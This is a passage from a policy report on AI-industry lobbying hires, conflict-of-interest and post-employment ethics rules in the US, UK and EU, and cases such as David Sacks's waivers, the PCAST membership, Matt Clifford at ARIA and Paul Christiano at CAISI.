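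At least three of the seven had left government since the start of 2025. Benjamin Merkel worked for Senator Patty Murray for 12 years and then spent a year as President Biden's liaison to the Senate. Jared Powell had been chief of staff to two members of the House. Justin Maturo was a congressman's deputy chief of staff until January 2026, and Anthropic (2026) listed him as a new lobbyist in the report it filed for January to March. But Anthony Cimino, who signed the July report, left his congressional committee in 2012. His contacts there are probably more out of date than his knowledge of how committees work.

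OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on January 20, covers the last quarter of 2025 but doesn't include enough information to calculate a matching share. It names four staff lobbyists and leaves the column for former government posts blank. Companies fill in that column only when they first list a lobbyist, so a blank doesn't mean that someone never worked in government. Anthropic's July report also leaves the column blank for all seven lobbyists.

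Anthropic's seven out of seven is not very surprising, since government experience is the obvious training for lobbying. A fair comparison would need the share at other technology companies. OpenAI has also hired experienced lobbyists from other technology companies. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest recruits came from Meta, TikTok and Google, though some of them may have worked in government earlier.

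The count also excludes outside lobbying firms. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid outside firms another $1.54 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI spent $2.22 million and paid outside firms $660,000. Bloomberg Government reported that Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, leads the AI policy practice at DLA Piper, one of OpenAI's outside firms. Large technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.99 million from April to June, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

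### Contacts, procedure or better policy?

The Revolving Door Project sees these hires as a way for AI companies to get weak regulation and government contracts. It argues that even officials forced out by Trump's cuts could have found work in other industries or other kinds of job, and that choosing to help an AI company gain political power is revealing. That choice may be evidence about the official, but it is weaker evidence of what the company gained. AI policy specialists also have fewer suitable employers than officials in general.

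The group's argument is more persuasive about the future. Biden's former officials can't give companies much access to Trump's administration, but some may return to government under the next Democratic president. A company that hires them now would then have friends in office, and may influence their views in the meantime. This would explain why labs hired so many people from the losing party. A simpler explanation is that these officials needed new jobs just as the labs were growing fast.

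Some of the officials on the group's own list seem useful mainly for what they know. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz came to OpenAI from the Commerce Department office that subsidized chip factories, where Dwyer directed the building of a $39 billion investment portfolio. OpenAI needs enormous numbers of chips, and people who have negotiated subsidy deals for the government understand which projects the government will support, even if all their former colleagues have left.

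On the present evidence, knowledge of government procedure explains the widest range of these hires. It can account for hires whose party is out of power, who left office long ago or whom the rules kept away from their old colleagues. Contacts probably matter most for recent congressional staff and for Lind. The explanation that these hires improve policy inside the company has the least support, because the evidence for it is mainly what the companies and their recruits have said about the jobs.

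The three explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test:

- **Contacts:** A lobbyist should become more valuable when old colleagues gain power and less valuable when they lose it. If control of the Senate passes from one party to the other, demand for the new majority's former staff should rise, and demand for the other party's should fall.
- **Knowledge of procedure:** Companies should hire more officials when regulation increases, the pattern Emery and Faccio reported, and should do so whichever party is in power. They should want career staff who wrote the details as well as famous politicians.
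- **Better policy inside the company:** The company should change its own rules after the official arrives, including in ways that cost it money. Drafts and minutes would show whether the official had argued for the change.

American lobbying reports can't settle the question by themselves. They list which parts of government a company contacted, but not which officials its lobbyists met. For example, Anthropic's reports for the first half of 2026 list Pentagon purchasing and the supply chain dispute among the subjects it lobbied on, but don't list the Defense Department among the bodies it lobbied. Lobbying reports also give a company's total lobbying spending, but not what it pays each in-house lobbyist. The study of former Senate staff could measure the value of a contact because lobbying firms report what each client pays them. That test is harder to repeat for labs that do more of their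 lobbying in-house.

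## What do ethics rules forbid, and what do they allow?

American ethics law rarely stops an official from taking a job at an AI company. It mainly limits which decisions she may take part in while she has a financial tie to the company, and whom she may contact on its behalf after she leaves government. Britain and the European Union can put conditions on the job itself.

The main U.S. rule on conflicts of interest, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that she knows affects her financial interests. The interests of her spouse, minor children and business partners count as hers, as do those of any company with which she is negotiating about a job. Investigating and giving advice count as taking part, so she can't avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to her boss.

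An official can always comply by recusing herself. If she wants to work on the matter, she has three other options.

She can sell the asset, which frees her to act at once. Suppose she must sell shares worth $600,000 that cost her $100,000. At a 20 percent capital gains rate, she would owe $100,000 in tax. She can postpone that tax if she gets a certificate of divestiture before selling and then puts the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. An official who sells before getting the certificate loses this benefit, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009).

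She can also rely on an exemption for small holdings. An official may work on a matter if she, her spouse and her minor children together own no more than $15,000 of stock in the companies that are parties to it. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised this limit from $5,000. The limit is $25,000 for companies that the matter affects but that aren't parties to it. In both cases, the exemption covers only publicly traded shares.

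Finally, she can ask for a waiver. Before she acts, the official responsible for her appointment must decide in writing that her interest is too small to be likely to affect her work. The test is looser for members of advisory committees, who can receive a waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI part-time, received waivers. The public can request copies of waivers, though agencies may withhold some of the information.

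### Why broad AI policy often falls outside the rules

A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. In the federal regulation's examples, a rule that applies only to meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a safety rule for every employer in the country is not. A proposal for broad health care reform isn't one either, although a limit on drug prices would be, because it focuses on drug companies.

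Some ethics rules apply only to a narrower group of particular matters, those "involving specific parties", such as a contract or an investigation of a named company. None of the regulation's examples concerns AI, but by analogy the rules would probably apply like this:

| Official's work | Section 208 | One-year rule on former employers | Permanent ban after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one lab's model under an agreement | Applies | Applies | Applies |
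| Drafting a rule for frontier labs only | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Writing a national AI strategy | Usually doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

An official who owns stock in an AI company can usually help write a strategy that promotes the whole industry. The usual justification is that a broad policy affects so many people that one official's gain hardly matters. This argument is less convincing for AI than for health care. A strategy to speed up permits for data centers may be meant to help the entire economy, but much of the early profit could go to a few companies.

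### Recruits and their former employers

An official who has sold all her shares may still feel loyal to her old colleagues. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) covers this for the first year after she resigns from a company. During that year, she should stay out of matters in which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. She makes the first judgment herself and an ethics official can overrule her, but neither may take her reputation for honesty into account.

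An agency can let an employee work on a matter despite doubts about her impartiality if the government's interest in her work outweighs those doubts. One factor is how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. One example in the regulation is a new employee at the Securities and Exchange Commission who recently worked for a brokerage. She may have to stay out of an insider trading investigation of the brokerage, but the agency might let her review one of the brokerage's routine filings.

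A small AI testing team would often have a good argument for such an exception, so the rule is likely to be weakest where a team depends most on people from labs. The agency has to put its permission in writing only if the employee asks, so outsiders may never learn of it.

A special payment from the old employer leads to a longer recusal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an official must stay out of the company's matters for two years if it paid her more than $10,000 after learning that she might enter government. Severance pay doesn't count if the company offers it to other departing staff on the same terms. The head of the agency can waive this recusal in writing if the payment was too small to make a reasonable person doubt her impartiality.

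Political appointees used to face further limits under ethics pledges that Presidents Clinton, Obama, Trump and Biden required by executive order (Congressional Research Service, *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Employee Restrictions*). Biden's pledge barred appointees from matters involving their former employers for two years instead of one (Department of the Interior, *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees Executive Order No. 13989*).

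Trump revoked Biden's ethics order on January 20, 2025, according to State and Federal Communications' *Biden’s Ethics Executive Order for Appointees Revoked* (2025). He had issued his own pledge in 2017 but did not do so this time. Akin Gump's *Ethics Changes for Trump Administration Appointees* explained that his appointees would follow the same post-employment rules as other federal staff unless he issued a new order. He appears not to have issued one, so no presidential ethics pledge binds appointees now. This makes little difference to most technical staff at CAISI, because the pledges covered only political appointees.

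### What former officials may not do

Section 207 of the same title of the U.S. Code contains the main bans on former officials:

| Former official | What she may not do for someone else | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who took a substantial part in a matter involving specific parties | Contact federal agencies or courts to influence that matter | Permanent |
| Anyone who had official responsibility for such a matter in her last year | Contact federal agencies or courts to influence that matter | 2 years |
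| Senior officials | Contact their former agency to seek official action on any matter | 1 year |
| Cabinet secretaries and top White House officials | Contact their former agency, or senior appointees elsewhere in the executive branch, to seek official action | 2 years |

These bans all concern contact with the government. A former official can start work at a lab the day after she leaves and advise her new colleagues on how to approach her old agency, as long as someone else contacts the agency. A separate one-year ban covers private advice, but only if the advice draws on confidential information about trade or treaty negotiations. Another law bars some officials who handled large contracts from accepting pay from the contractor for a year.

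Whether someone counts as "senior" depends largely on salary. The threshold is 86.5 percent of a set executive pay rate, or a little under $200,000. Congress allows the Office of Government Ethics to lift the one-year ban for certain posts if the ban makes it too hard to find qualified people and lifting it wouldn't create a risk of undue influence.

The limits on former congressional staff are narrower. A well-paid aide to a House member can't lobby that member or the member's staff for a year after leaving, but she can lobby other members' offices immediately. Former senators may not lobby anyone in Congress for two years.

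### A tester who returns to her old lab

A hypothetical example shows how the rules apply together. A researcher leaves a privately held lab for a full-time job at CAISI that pays $180,000. She owns $400,000 of the lab's shares and has another $200,000 of unvested shares, which she would normally receive only by staying at the lab.

If the lab's usual policy cancels unvested shares when someone resigns, she loses them and they create no conflict. If a written policy lets everyone who leaves keep them, she generally may too, but they remain a financial interest. If the lab makes an exception because she is joining the government, the two-year recusal applies, since the benefit is worth more than $10,000. Receiving shares after she has started work could also raise questions under the law against outside pay for government service.

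While she owns the shares, she can't test her old lab's models without a waiver. If she sells the shares, the one-year rule still applies, although CAISI could allow her to take part in the tests. After that year, she may test the models.

Shares in a private lab may be difficult to sell, and she might need the lab's permission. Needing permission would give the lab some power over an official who tests its competitors. If she had worked for Meta, or for Google DeepMind, whose parent company Alphabet is listed, she could normally sell her shares on the stock market, or keep up to $15,000 of them. The federal regulation suggests a standing order with a broker to sell whenever their value rises above that limit. Shares in a private lab have no such exemption, so even $1,000 of them could disqualify her.

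OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public in July 2026. Once a lab is listed, its former staff can use the exemption for small holdings. But they may have to wait several months to sell, because companies often restrict sales by existing shareholders after a listing.

If she keeps her shares and CAISI asks her to test a rival lab's model, it is unclear whether she may. The regulation gives the example of an adviser to the Food and Drug Administration who reviews a new cancer drug while owning $20,000 of stock in the company that makes the only similar drug. Approving the new drug would reduce that company's sales, so the adviser has a conflict. The adviser can take part only because the shares are publicly traded and worth less than $25,000. The CAISI researcher's shares meet neither condition.

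But section 208 applies only if the test would have a direct and predictable effect on her old lab's value. CAISI can't block a model's release, and a bad result might not change what customers buy. Her conflict would be clearer if a federal agency were choosing between the two labs and had asked CAISI to compare their models. She would be safest selling the shares or asking for a waiver before testing any close competitor.

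The one-year rule doesn't settle the question either, because it covers matters in which her former employer is a party, and here the party is the rival. The rule allows her to raise other doubts about her impartiality with an ethics official, but she would have to recognize the problem herself.

After two years at CAISI, she decides to return to her old lab. Once she starts looking for a job there, federal regulations on seeking employment require her to stay out of matters that affect the lab's finances. When she begins negotiating, section 208 also treats the lab's financial interests as hers, even if she has sold all her shares, so testing a rival becomes riskier again. The rules don't require CAISI to recheck a test she finished the week before she applied, although the patent study suggests that officials may favor future employers well before they change jobs. She could favor the lab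 by being unusually harsh on its rival.

Section 207 does not prevent her from taking the job. The permanent ban stops her from contacting the government on the lab's behalf about the test she ran on its rival, but the lab would seldom ask her to. If she had tested the lab's own model, she could never argue with officials about that test. A later version of the model might count as a new matter, depending on how much the facts overlap and how much time has passed.

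Because she earned $180,000, the one-year ban for senior officials doesn't apply. She could call her former CAISI colleagues on her first day back and discuss the lab's next model. She could also use her general knowledge of how CAISI tests models to help the lab prepare.

She probably can't pass on the rival's confidential information. Trade secret law protects some of it, and she may have signed a confidentiality agreement. But it would be hard to prove she had used what she learned. If she knows that a certain attack defeated the rival's safeguards, she may try it first on her own lab's model without telling anyone why. This could make that model safer and also give her lab an advantage the rival never agreed to.

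### Appointees with investments in AI

In 2026, ProPublica analyzed financial disclosures by Trump's political appointees and found that 380 appointees or their spouses had stock in the chipmaker Nvidia or other financial ties to it. More than 320 had ties to Alphabet, and more than 240 to Meta. ProPublica's database covers more than 2,300 officials, so roughly one in six had a tie to Nvidia.

These totals don't show how many appointees had a conflict of interest. Many wealthy Americans own shares in these companies, and some of the appointees' holdings may be small enough for the exemption. To find a violation, an investigator would have to match an official's holdings to a particular matter the official worked on.

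Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, is a better test because he leads much of the administration's work on AI infrastructure. His department oversees most of the federal land the administration has offered for data centers. Much of his wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. Save Our Parks, a group that campaigns for public lands, calculated from his 2026 disclosure that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of those investments were in AI companies. The group identified AI companies from their marketing materials, which may be too broad a method because many software companies now advertise some use of AI.

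Burgum agreed to resign from his positions at Arthur Ventures when he took office, but he kept his financial interests. The department said he had met his ethics and disclosure obligations, and that any suggestion that his investments drove his decisions was "false and completely unsupported".

Ethics lawyers and professors told ProPublica that his investments appeared acceptable under section 208. One likely reason is that a general policy of building data centers on public land isn't clearly a "particular matter." The policy also might not directly or predictably benefit a software company in his portfolio. That could change if he decided on a permit for a company he had invested in.

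Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, argued that Burgum's support for data centers conflicted with the noncriminal rules on appearances. Richard Painter, the former Bush White House ethics lawyer, said he would have insisted that Burgum recuse himself. The one-year rule may not require recusal here, because it mainly concerns matters involving specific parties. But ethics lawyers can advise more caution than the law requires, and Painter's comment suggests that those in earlier administrations sometimes did.

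Burgum's predecessors also differed from him. Deb Haaland, who held the post under Biden, had no direct investments in companies the department regulated. Sally Jewell, who served under Obama, agreed to sell her oil and gas stocks.

Steve Pearce runs the Bureau of Land Management, part of Burgum's department, which is reviewing permits for about 15 data centers. He disclosed shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, and promised to sell many of his AI investments. But he did not promise to sell his stake in Titan Development, a real estate company that has managed several land purchases for data centers in the Southwest. An agency spokesperson said he complied with all federal ethics requirements. If Titan applied to the bureau for a permit, he would clearly have to stay out of the matter because it would involve a specific party, but his support for data centers in general is much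 harder to challenge.

A case from medicine shows why shares in private companies are hard to supervise. Alicia Jackson became head of a federal health research agency in October 2025 while keeping at least $115,000 of stock in Evernow, a menopause care company she founded. She also had stock options whose value she reported as "not readily ascertainable". She had money in more than 60 funds that she said didn't disclose their investments to her, according to ProPublica.

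An official can't easily recuse herself from helping a company if she doesn't know she has a stake in it. A draft memo would have given Jackson a waiver for 30 investments, but Evernow was not among them. It is unclear whether the department ever approved the waiver. The department later put her on leave without publicly giving a reason. Evernow said Jackson no longer had a financial interest in the company.

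Ethics officials are supposed to catch such problems by reading disclosures and asking questions. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, calculated that the federal government had 274 fewer full-time ethics officials by the end of 2025. It also found that Trump appointees failed to file nearly 420 required disclosure reports that year, almost four times as many as in Biden's last full year.

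Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* lists two under section 208 for the 2026 fiscal year. This could mean either that most officials comply or that prosecutors seldom learn of violations or can't prove that an official knew a decision would affect her finances.

### Permission to take a job in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require many former ministers and civil servants to seek permission before taking outside work. The restrictions can last up to two years after they leave government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments used to advise on cases involving the most senior people, such as Rishi Sunak.

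The government closed the committee in October 2025 and divided its work. The Prime Minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles former ministers, while the Civil Service Commission handles the most senior civil servants and special advisers. Departments decide on more junior staff. The government also said it would expect former ministers who seriously broke the rules to return their severance pay.

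A UK AISI researcher moving to a lab would usually apply to her own department for approval. The department would consider, among other things, whether she had seen commercially sensitive information about the lab's competitors. The British rules address this problem, which section 207 largely doesn't cover in the American example. The department could make her wait before starting or keep her off certain work at the lab. But the rules are not a statute, so breaking them isn't a crime, and the department may find it hard to check what she does there.

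Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations requires officials to tell the European Commission about any job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work during their last three years and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can attach conditions or forbid it. If the Commission doesn't reply within 30 working days, the official may take the job. For 12 months after leaving, senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues on matters they handled.

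These rules also cover contract staff, including the specialists the AI Office is hiring. The Commission could forbid one of them from joining a lab whose model she had investigated. But it has been reluctant to use this power, and in 2022 the European Ombudsman urged it to impose temporary bans on new jobs more often. A long ban would also be hard to justify to a young engineer on a one-year contract, because it could last longer than her job at the Commission.

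### Do cooling-off rules work?

The best evidence on the American one-year ban comes from *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao. Using federal payroll records, they found an unusual number of officials earning just below the salary at which the ban begins, which suggests that some gave up raises or promotions to avoid the restriction.

The effect was strongest in agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent dealings with well-paid industries. Kalmenovitz and his coauthors estimated that 32 percent of regulators in those agencies responded to the incentive, giving up about 5 percent of their potential pay. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

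This is good evidence that officials value their future access to former colleagues. The ban lets them take any industry job and only delays certain contacts, yet some accept lower pay to avoid it. The link with weaker regulation is less certain, since officials who prefer industry careers may differ from their colleagues in other ways. An agency may also lose good candidates for senior posts if they don't want to cross the threshold. Even so, Kalmenovitz and his coauthors estimated that abolishing the ban would distort officials' incentives slightly more than keeping it.

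The salary threshold could complicate recruiting AI researchers. If CAISI raised pay to compete with labs, as UK AISI has done, more of its technical staff could cross the threshold and face the one-year ban. This would help limit lobbying, but some candidates might prefer a lower salary to avoid the ban. The government could lift the ban for those posts, but it would then lose the protection against lobbying.

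A ban on taking lab jobs would cost recruits much more than a ban on contacts. Suppose an official earns $150,000 in government and could earn $600,000 at a lab. If a one-year ban forced her to take another job at her government salary, it would cost her $450,000, or three years of government pay. Some people would still accept the post, but the government would have fewer candidates to choose from.

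Agencies told the Government Accountability Office that some candidates turned down temporary placements because of ethics restrictions. No study has measured how many AI researchers would refuse government jobs if the rules were stricter.

### Proposals for stricter rules

During his 2024 campaign, Trump promised to work to ban federal officials from taking jobs at companies they regulate. PolitiFact found that he had not followed up. Watchdog groups including Common Cause have urged him to issue a new ethics order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. The groups had praised his first-term pledge, which included a five-year limit on lobbying by former appointees. Trump canceled that pledge as he left office in 2021, so even a strict executive order may offer little lasting protection.

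A law would be harder to cancel. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, first introduced in 2018, would bar the largest companies, measured by revenue or market value, from hiring former senior officials for four years. It might cover Google but miss a smaller lab that is just as interested in what a government tester knows. It also focuses on senior officials, while the people who know most about a model's weaknesses may be fairly junior.

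Bills about officials' investments have a similar gap. In July 2025, a Senate committee approved Senator Josh Hawley's bill to stop members of Congress, and later presidents and vice presidents, from owning individual stocks. The bill would not have covered CAISI's testers.

Narrower changes would fit the CAISI example better. The government could apply the same rules to a recruit's tests of their old lab and of its close competitors, and require written reasons for any exception. It could also bar former testers for a year from doing lab work that draws directly on what they learned about that lab's rivals. That would be hard to enforce, but it would let researchers return to industry without spending a year out of work.

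## Can one person advise a government and work for an AI company at the same time?

In the United States, a person can lawfully do both. The usual way is to become a special government employee, who may work for the government on up to 130 days in any 365-day period while keeping a private job. According to the federal ethics office's guide *Special Government Employees*, Congress decided that the government could not get the expertise it needed if temporary advisers had to give up their careers.

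The 130-day limit amounts to half-time work, since a normal working year has about 260 days. A day counts if the government pays the adviser for it or if she does more than trivial official work. A one-line email from her company's office might not count, but an afternoon of policy calls would. Her status depends on how many days the agency expects her to work, so she doesn't automatically lose it partway through the year if she unexpectedly goes over 130.

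The main conflict-of-interest law still applies to a special government employee, but other rules are looser. Her company may pay her for time she spends on government work, which is normally a crime for a full-time official. She may also represent her company before federal agencies in more situations than a full-time official may. Her financial disclosure is often confidential, so outsiders can't compare her investments with her decisions. But she can't use the certificates that let other officials postpone tax when they sell assets.

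An adviser with a conflict of interest faces the same waiver test as other officials unless she sits on a federal advisory committee. Committee members face a looser test, which could excuse a very large financial interest if the adviser is hard to replace. In AI, the people who are hardest to replace often have the largest financial interests.

Committee members may also work on general policies that affect their employer along with the rest of its industry. This exemption covers interests that come from the job, but not from owning the employer's stock.

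Britain has no equivalent of the American 130-day category. Ministers usually appoint unpaid advisers directly, and the department decides what the advisers must declare and which subjects they must avoid. No criminal law like the American conflict statute backs these arrangements, so they depend heavily on the department's judgment.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when Trump took office in January 2025. Fortune (2024) had reported that he wouldn't have to sell or publicly disclose his assets but would have to follow the recusal rules. Full recusal was not practical because AI and cryptocurrency were his whole job, so Sacks sold some investments and the White House gave him waivers for others.

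The first waiver, in March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. Senator Elizabeth Warren described its terms in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. He kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies, worth less than 3.8 percent of his investments, and interests in funds that held or might buy crypto assets. The White House accepted that his work could change the value of these holdings but considered them too small to affect his integrity.

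If Sacks had $1 billion in investments, a 3.8 percent share would be worth $38 million. Warren asked for the total because Sacks's disclosure form was not public. Without that figure, nobody outside the government could judge how much money was at stake.

The waiver covered matters "of general applicability" in the crypto industry, which would include rules for the whole industry but probably not a government contract with one of his companies. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* less exactly called it a blanket waiver.

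A second White House memo, in June, dealt with AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in hyperscalers and companies that built foundation models, including xAI and Meta. In December, NPR reported that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). The New York Times counted 449 of these among 708 technology investments, according to Gizmodo.

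Many of these companies may use AI without building models, so their number is a poor guide to how much Sacks could gain from any one policy. But the investments would tend to rise in value together if the government adopted policies that helped the whole industry. In December 2025, Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An official who considered one company at a time might judge each possible gain from such an order too small to matter, even if the total was large.

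Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that let Sacks profit from his position. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. The tax rule supports his claim that he lost money, since he couldn't postpone tax on his gains. His claim that the office approved the waivers is harder to check. The White House said in the March memo that it had consulted the office but made the decision itself, and Warren couldn't tell whether the office had agreed.

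Sacks dismissed the Times investigation as an "anti-truth" hit job, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he was grateful for Sacks, according to SpaceDaily. Altman was not neutral, because OpenAI had lobbied for the order against state laws.

Sacks may have had a more direct conflict of interest over computer chips. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that he negotiated a deal in May 2025 that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies. According to the group, he had invested in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, but it did not give the size or dates of the investment, which an investigator would need to show that he broke a rule.

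None of these reports shows that Sacks favored a policy because of his investments. Stephen Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he worried less about the conflicts than about Sacks's judgment. Bannon's concern was that Sacks cared only about the technology industry's growth, which would have remained a concern even if Sacks had sold every share.

Members of Congress also questioned whether Sacks had stayed within the 130-day limit. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), eight of them calculated that he would have reached it on July 25, 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and Sacks had said he wanted to spend half his time in each place. Half of a five-day week, over 52 weeks, is exactly 130 days, so under that plan any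 official work on his days in California would have put him over the limit. When the members wrote in September, the public could not check how many days he had worked.

Sacks left the post in March 2026, after about 14 months. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee.

### The President's technology council

Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science* (2026) named 13 other members. They include Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta; Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google; Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD; Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, which rents out computing power for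 AI; and Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies.

*Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* (Garisto, 2026) described the unusual mix of members on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) noted that the council has almost no university scientists. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI companies or projects.

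The council can only make recommendations, so its members have less formal power than Sacks had in the White House. But they can put their case to the president, and those who serve as special government employees can seek waivers under the looser test for advisory committees. Much of the council's advice will also concern broad policy that the conflict law doesn't cover.

Recusal can't work on this council, because hardly any of its 13 members would remain if everyone with a stake in AI left the room. If only one member had a stake, the others could challenge his advice or discuss AI without him. Some of the members' interests conflict. Meta, for example, buys chips from Nvidia and would like to pay less for them. But most members would gain from faster data center permits and more federal spending on AI. Eric Schmidt's AI commission also had industry members, but its critics focused mainly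 on his undisclosed investments, whereas the companies behind this council's members are well known.

By June, Sacks had stepped back from day-to-day AI policy, according to Axios. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing Sacks's work in the White House.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They formed Detachment 201, which advises the Army on adopting commercial technology. The four were Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up.

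The Army expected them to serve for about 120 hours a year, or 15 eight-hour days. It said they would not pass military information to their companies or work on projects that could benefit those companies. Federal law generally treats reserve officers as special government employees while they are on active duty for training, so the part-time rules also apply to some military service.

These limits are sensible for decisions about contracts but harder to apply to advice. An executive can help his own company without mentioning it, by telling the Army to buy software faster or rely more on commercial AI. The Army wanted the four men's advice because they knew how companies like theirs worked, and those companies wanted military customers.

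Days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The timing is poor evidence that Weil's commission helped OpenAI, because the contract must have been in preparation before the ceremony. But the Army did give a rank to an executive whose company was about to become a significant supplier. Anyone testing the safeguards later would need to know which projects the officers advised on and who bid for them.

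### Matt Clifford at ARIA and Anthropic

A British government department approved a similar arrangement, but it lasted less than a week. Matt Clifford had helped create the government's AI taskforce and written its AI action plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. He joined Anthropic as managing director for international affairs on September 2, 2026, planning to remain ARIA's chair.

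He would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, including the British government. According to The Stack, he would report to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the company's chief global affairs officer, in a team of 70. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes the Anthropic job as full-time.

ARIA said that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had reviewed Clifford's two roles and agreed to safeguards. He would stay out of any ARIA business that might create a conflict of interest. The agency had already bought a commercial license from Anthropic, and Anthropic said that he had no part in the discussions about the license and no access to them. ARIA's executives handled them with outside lawyers.

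Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called Matt Clifford's position a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford announced on September 7 that he would leave ARIA, which he chaired. He said he didn't want his new job at Anthropic to distract from the agency's work, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

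No one has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and his resignation doesn't show that the safeguards failed, since they had barely begun. But they covered only part of the problem. Even if he stayed out of a discussion about a software license, the executives who handled it would still answer to a board he chaired. He would also still be representing Anthropic to the government that had appointed him to ARIA, which stepping back at ARIA wouldn't change.

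Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian he was also concerned that someone who moves to a company soon after handling AI policy may take detailed knowledge with them and weaken the government's position when it later wants to be cautious. This concern would remain after Clifford left ARIA.

The government asked Clifford to stay until November 6 while it looked for a new ARIA chair. He agreed to further safeguards for that period, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). A short overlap may be acceptable when a longer one is not, because a sudden vacancy also harms an agency. Onwurah still wanted to see the department's conflict assessments, which would show whether officials had considered Clifford's dealings with the government for Anthropic or only the company's dealings with ARIA.

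### Paul Christiano at CAISI and OpenAI

On September 9, two days after Clifford's announcement, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who became the US AI Safety Institute's first head of AI safety. The foundation described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI and said that at CAISI he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

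Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he would join both OpenAI boards and described his CAISI work in the past tense. According to the Foundation's own announcement, which is the better source, he is a full member of its board but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His observer status probably understates his influence, because the Foundation controls the company and he also joined the Foundation committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

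The Foundation did not give his legal status at CAISI. He may be a special government employee, but his title of senior adviser doesn't prove it. His status would determine how many days he can work and whether the looser rules on outside pay apply to him. It is also unclear whether CAISI has changed his role since September.

The conflict-of-interest law treats an organization's financial interests as belonging to any official who sits on its board. The Foundation holds a large stake in the OpenAI company, so Christiano would have a conflict in many OpenAI matters even if he owned no shares and took no pay.

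Christiano's recusal is unusually broad and covers all model evaluations. If it covered only OpenAI's models, he could still test a model from Anthropic or Google, and a harsh result might help OpenAI. The broader recusal removes that risk. But testing models is one of CAISI's main tasks and one of the things Christiano is best at, so the recusal also removes much of the agency's reason for having him.

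He could still help CAISI with research methods or explain how a risk might arise. But a testing standard for all frontier labs would affect OpenAI, and the Foundation did not explain whether such a standard counts as an OpenAI matter. If it does, he would have even less to do at CAISI, but otherwise he could help design the tests that OpenAI's models must undergo.

The published terms also cover only his work at CAISI. Like the hypothetical tester who returns to her old lab, he may know rival models' weaknesses, and that knowledge could affect which questions he asks on OpenAI's safety committee.

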